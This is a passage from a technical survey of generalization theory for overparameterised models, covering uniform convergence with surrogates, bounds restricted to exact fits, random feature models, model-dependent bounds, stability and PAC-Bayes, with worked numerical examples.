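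For least-squares regression with more parameters than samples, Negrea and colleagues use as a surrogate the least-norm fit to the same inputs with the label noise removed. This surrogate can't fit the noisy labels, so its training error is about σ², and the last bracket accounts for the unavoidable gap. The uniform deviation over all such surrogates goes to zero under the "benign" conditions of Bartlett, Long, Lugosi and Tsigler. These require that few input directions, relative to n, have large variance, and that many more than n directions share the remaining variance.

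Negrea and colleagues first claimed the result under weaker conditions, then corrected it after Alexander Tsigler found an error. The corrected risk bound essentially matches the earlier one by Bartlett and colleagues. It shows that uniform convergence can supply part of the argument, but it doesn't give a new guarantee. Computing this surrogate also requires the noiseless labels, which aren't available in practice.

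A second example shows how little information a surrogate may need to discard. The inputs are strings of 100 random bits, and the classifier errs only on inputs whose bitwise opposite is in the training set. For 1,000 examples its true error is at most 8 × 10⁻²⁸, although the two-sided deviation over the possible outputs is almost 1. The surrogate averages over random values for the first k bits of every training example, which gives a bound of 15 for k = 10 but 0.014 for k = 20. However, the classifier is built from the correct labelling rule, so the example concerns proof methods rather than learning.

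### Restricting the class to exact fits

Another remedy is to apply the bound only to predictors with zero training error. This set depends on the sample, but classical learning theory has long used such bounds for noiseless data. Zhou and colleagues study the noisy case in a linear model with a few useful input coordinates and very many "junk" coordinates of total variance λ.

The least-norm predictor ŵ that fits all the labels spreads their noise over the junk coordinates, where it has almost no effect on predictions for new inputs. If λ is small compared with n, the true error of ŵ tends to σ², the lowest possible value. But its squared length is about σ²n/λ, and the largest deviation in a ball big enough to contain it is of order σ²√(n/λ). For n = 10,000 and λ = 100, this is of order 10σ², and it grows without limit as n/λ grows.

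Two-sided bounds remain too loose even when the class is restricted to typical outputs of the algorithm. Suppose there are no useful coordinates, so the labels Y are pure noise with variance σ². A predictor trained on the inputs −X and labels Y outputs −Y on X. Its squared error on (X, Y) is then (4/n)‖Y‖², or about 4σ², while its true error is about σ². The deviation is about 3σ², three times the value needed to prove the predictor optimal. Zhou and colleagues extend this lower bound to models with useful coordinates and to many interpolation methods.

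For predictors that fit the labels exactly and have length at most α‖ŵ‖, however, the largest true error tends to α²σ². We can see where this comes from by adding a vector r to ŵ. To preserve the fit, r must be perpendicular to every sample, and hence also to ŵ. The length limit then gives ‖r‖² ≤ (α² − 1)‖ŵ‖². The largest variance of an input in a direction that the samples miss is about λ/n, so r adds at most

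(λ/n)(α² − 1)(σ²n/λ) = (α² − 1)σ²

to the true error, apart from terms that vanish. A predictor 10% longer than necessary therefore has true error at most 1.21σ² in the limit. Neither a small norm nor an exact fit is enough alone in this model, but the combination is.

Earlier bounds of this kind were too loose to prove that the least-norm fit is optimal, which requires a factor that tends to 1. Zhou and colleagues cite one such bound with a factor of 200,000 log³ n, or about 1.6 × 10⁸ at n = 10,000 with natural logarithms.

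Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, prove such a bound for Gaussian inputs with any covariance. Every linear predictor of length at most B that fits the data exactly has true error at most

(1 + γ) B² E‖x‖² / n,

where B is at least the length of the true weight vector and γ goes to zero as n grows. Combined with a bound on the length of ŵ, a refined version recovers the known conditions under which ŵ is optimal. The method also covers other norms, such as the sum of absolute weights.

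The general theorem behind this bound allows a constant as large as 66 in its version of γ. With that constant and 99% confidence, the theorem requires about 20,000 samples to apply and about two million to reduce 1 + γ to 1.1. The proof depends on Gaussian inputs and linear predictors. Koehler and colleagues expect similar bounds to hold more widely but do not prove them for other distributions.

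### The gap in a shallow network with fixed hidden weights

*Exact Gap between Generalization Error and Uniform Convergence in Random Feature Models* (Yang, Bai and Mei, 2021) calculates the three quantities for a network closer to those in this report. Its hidden weights are random, and training adjusts only the output weights. Inputs are uniform on a sphere, the target is linear, and the width, the sample size and the input dimension d grow in proportion.

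Yang and colleagues derive exact limiting formulas under technical assumptions, then evaluate the formulas to infer how each quantity depends on n/d when the network is very wide. The ball in the table is a fixed factor larger than an exact fit requires.

| Quantity | Noisy labels | Noiseless labels |
|---|---|---|
| Squared norm needed to fit the data | Grows like n/d | Constant |
| Largest gap in the norm ball | Grows like (n/d)^(1/2) | Falls like (n/d)^(−1/2) |
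| Largest true error among exact fits in the ball | Constant | Falls like (n/d)^(−1) |
| True error of the least-norm fit | Noise level plus a term like (n/d)^(−1) | Falls like (n/d)^(−2) |

With noisy labels, the norm-ball bound grows tenfold when the amount of data grows a hundredfold. Restricting the class to functions that fit the data exactly keeps the bound finite, but it never approaches the noise level. The bound of Zhou and colleagues also stays above the noise level, by (α² − 1)σ² for any fixed α above 1.

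Without noise, the ordinary bound, the bound over exact fits and the true error all go to zero as the data grows. The ordinary bound therefore proves that the network learns, but greatly underestimates how fast. A hundredfold increase in data lowers the ordinary bound by a factor of 10, the bound over exact fits by 100 and the true error by 10,000. Both bounds correctly predict that the error falls as the network gets wider.

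### Bounds computed from the trained network

A bound could also be computed from the trained predictor, for example from its norm and the sample size n. Bartlett and Long (2020) prove in *Failures of model-dependent generalization bounds for least-norm interpolation* that, for least-norm linear regression, no bound on the excess risk that uses only the trained predictor and n can be both valid and tight across all the distributions they consider.

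The theorem depends on restricting what the bound may use. As Koehler and colleagues explain, it does not apply to bounds that use the training error or the noise level. Their own result uses the fact that the training error is zero, and it bounds the gap L − L_n instead of the excess L − σ², so the two theorems are compatible.

Even a bound that uses the whole training set can fail to track the true error. Consider N equally likely inputs, with N much larger than the sample size n, and a class that contains every labelling of them. In the first case, the true labelling is a random f and the algorithm always returns f, so its true error is zero. In the second case, the true labelling is a random h and the algorithm returns a random f that agrees with h on the sample, so its true error is close to 1/2. The training set and the returned function have the same joint distribution in both cases,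 so a bound computed only from them cannot reliably be close to the true error in both.

The training set and f have the same joint distribution in both cases. A bound computed from them that is valid in the second case must usually be close to 1/2, so it is usually close to 1/2 in the first case too, where that is far too large. *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (2023) proves more generally that, for overparameterised models, every bound based on the training set and the learned predictor is not tight for some algorithm and distribution.

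The order of the quantifiers still allows useful bounds. For example, a bound that is tight only for gradient descent on natural images would not contradict the result, because it would use information about the algorithm and the distribution. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) compared more than 40 measures of generalization on over 10,000 convolutional networks, and found surprising failures as well as some promising candidates.

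### Stability and PAC-Bayes

A training algorithm is *uniformly stable* at level β if replacing one example in any dataset changes the trained model's loss at any point by at most β. The expected gap between true and training error is then at most β, and this bound does not depend on a class of functions. But the definition also covers datasets with random labels. If we take the measured gap of the 512-neuron network on random labels as its expected value, β must be at least 0.89 for that training procedure, so the bound gives almost no information about the gap on true labels.

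Katende (2026), in *A Function-Space Stability Boundary for Generalization in Interpolating Learning Systems*, lets the level depend on the dataset. Let Δ_t be the distance after t steps between the predictors trained on two datasets that differ in one example. If

Δ_(t+1) ≤ a_t Δ_t + b_t,

then unrolling the recursion bounds the final distance, and with it the expected gap. The result depends strongly on a_t. Over 1,000 steps with constant b, the bound on the distance is about 100b for a_t = 0.99 and about 2 million times b for a_t = 1.01. Training that amplifies small differences even slightly can therefore make the certificate useless.

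Katende also sketches a proof that the certificate can't be small in some regression problems where an exact fit has nearly optimal risk. The noise argument gives a similar conclusion directly. An exact fit to noisy labels has an expected gap of at least σ², so any certificate that bounds this gap must average at least σ², whether or not it uses uniform convergence.

PAC-Bayes bounds concern a random network drawn from a distribution Q that training may choose. They compare Q with a distribution P fixed before the data arrive. For a loss between 0 and 1, one standard version bounds the average gap by

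√((KL(Q, P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / (2n)),

where the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL measures how far Q is from P. If both are Gaussian with standard deviation s per weight, centred at the trained and initial weights, KL is the squared distance between the centres divided by 2s². For n = 60,000 and 99% confidence, a gap of 0.1 then allows the weights to move about 49s. The bound is useful if the network still fits the data after noise of size s in every weight.

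In 2017, Dziugaite and Roy used this method to compute bounds below the trivial value of 1 for networks with many more parameters than training examples. These bounds apply to the randomly perturbed network, and extending them to the unperturbed network requires another argument. Litman and Guo (2026) note in *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning* that the KL term becomes useful at practical scale once P is optimised along the training path, which makes the bound depend on that path.

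### Data geometry and other proposals

Bapu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Architecture Independent Generalization Bounds for Overparametrized Deep ReLU Networks*, bound the error on a given test set by its distance from the training set. Suppose f fits every training example exactly and has Lipschitz constant K. For a test example (x', y') and any training example (x, y),

|f(x') − y'| ≤ K‖x' − x‖ + |y − y'|.

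Choosing the best training example for each test example and averaging the squares gives a bound that does not depend on the number of parameters or require independent samples. A sharper version first applies the trained first-layer weights to x' − x. On MNIST, Bapu and colleagues report agreement to within 22% of the true test error on average.

The comparison requires labelled test data, and anyone who has such data can measure the test error directly. The architecture-independent version also applies only when there are no more training examples than input dimensions, which for MNIST means at most 784 examples. Its explicit solution is a least-norm linear fit followed by a lower limit on the outputs. The remaining layers copy the result, so adding more of them doesn't affect the bound.

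The bound of Yu and colleagues for shallow classifiers still relies on Rademacher complexity. It avoids the noise limit by assuming that a smaller reference network makes no errors. For 784 inputs and a reference network of width 10 with outputs of absolute value at least 1, the bound contains a term of about 24,000/√n, multiplied by an unspecified constant. Without the constant, this term is about 100 at n = 60,000, so the theorem describes how accuracy depends on width and sample size but does not guarantee the accuracy of a network on MNIST.

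Litman and Guo instead follow the network's outputs during training. They use the term "reservoir" for the directions in which training has not reduced the loss, and prove that errors in those directions do not affect test predictions. For squared loss, they show that the change in test outputs is a linear function of the change in training outputs. In one experiment, the predicted and actual changes had a correlation of 0.991 and a relative error of 0.165.

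These results apply to networks whose features change substantially during training, which many earlier theories exclude. But if a network fits every noisy label exactly, training has removed the whole error and left none in the reservoir, so the exact result does not cover the fitted noise. For that noise, the theory relies on a stability assumption and separate estimates of how stochastic gradient descent averages it out.

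*Conjugate Learning Theory* (Qi, 2026) derives bounds from the largest possible loss, the information the network discards, and the conditional entropy of the features given the labels. The theory assumes a finite set of possible inputs. Digital images satisfy this, but there are about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ greyscale images of 28 × 28 pixels with 256 levels, so finiteness alone gives no useful sample size.

Nagarajan and Kolter argued that a full explanation needs a bound that is small, varies with width and depth as the test error does, applies to the unmodified network, grows with the share of random labels, and falls with n as fast as the test error. In 2019, they knew of no bound that met all of the first four conditions. In 2026, Litman and Guo still call uniform bounds based on VC dimension, Rademacher complexity or weight norms vacuous at practical scale. Zhao is more cautious, writing that uniform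 bounds for interpolating models may be valid but numerically loose.
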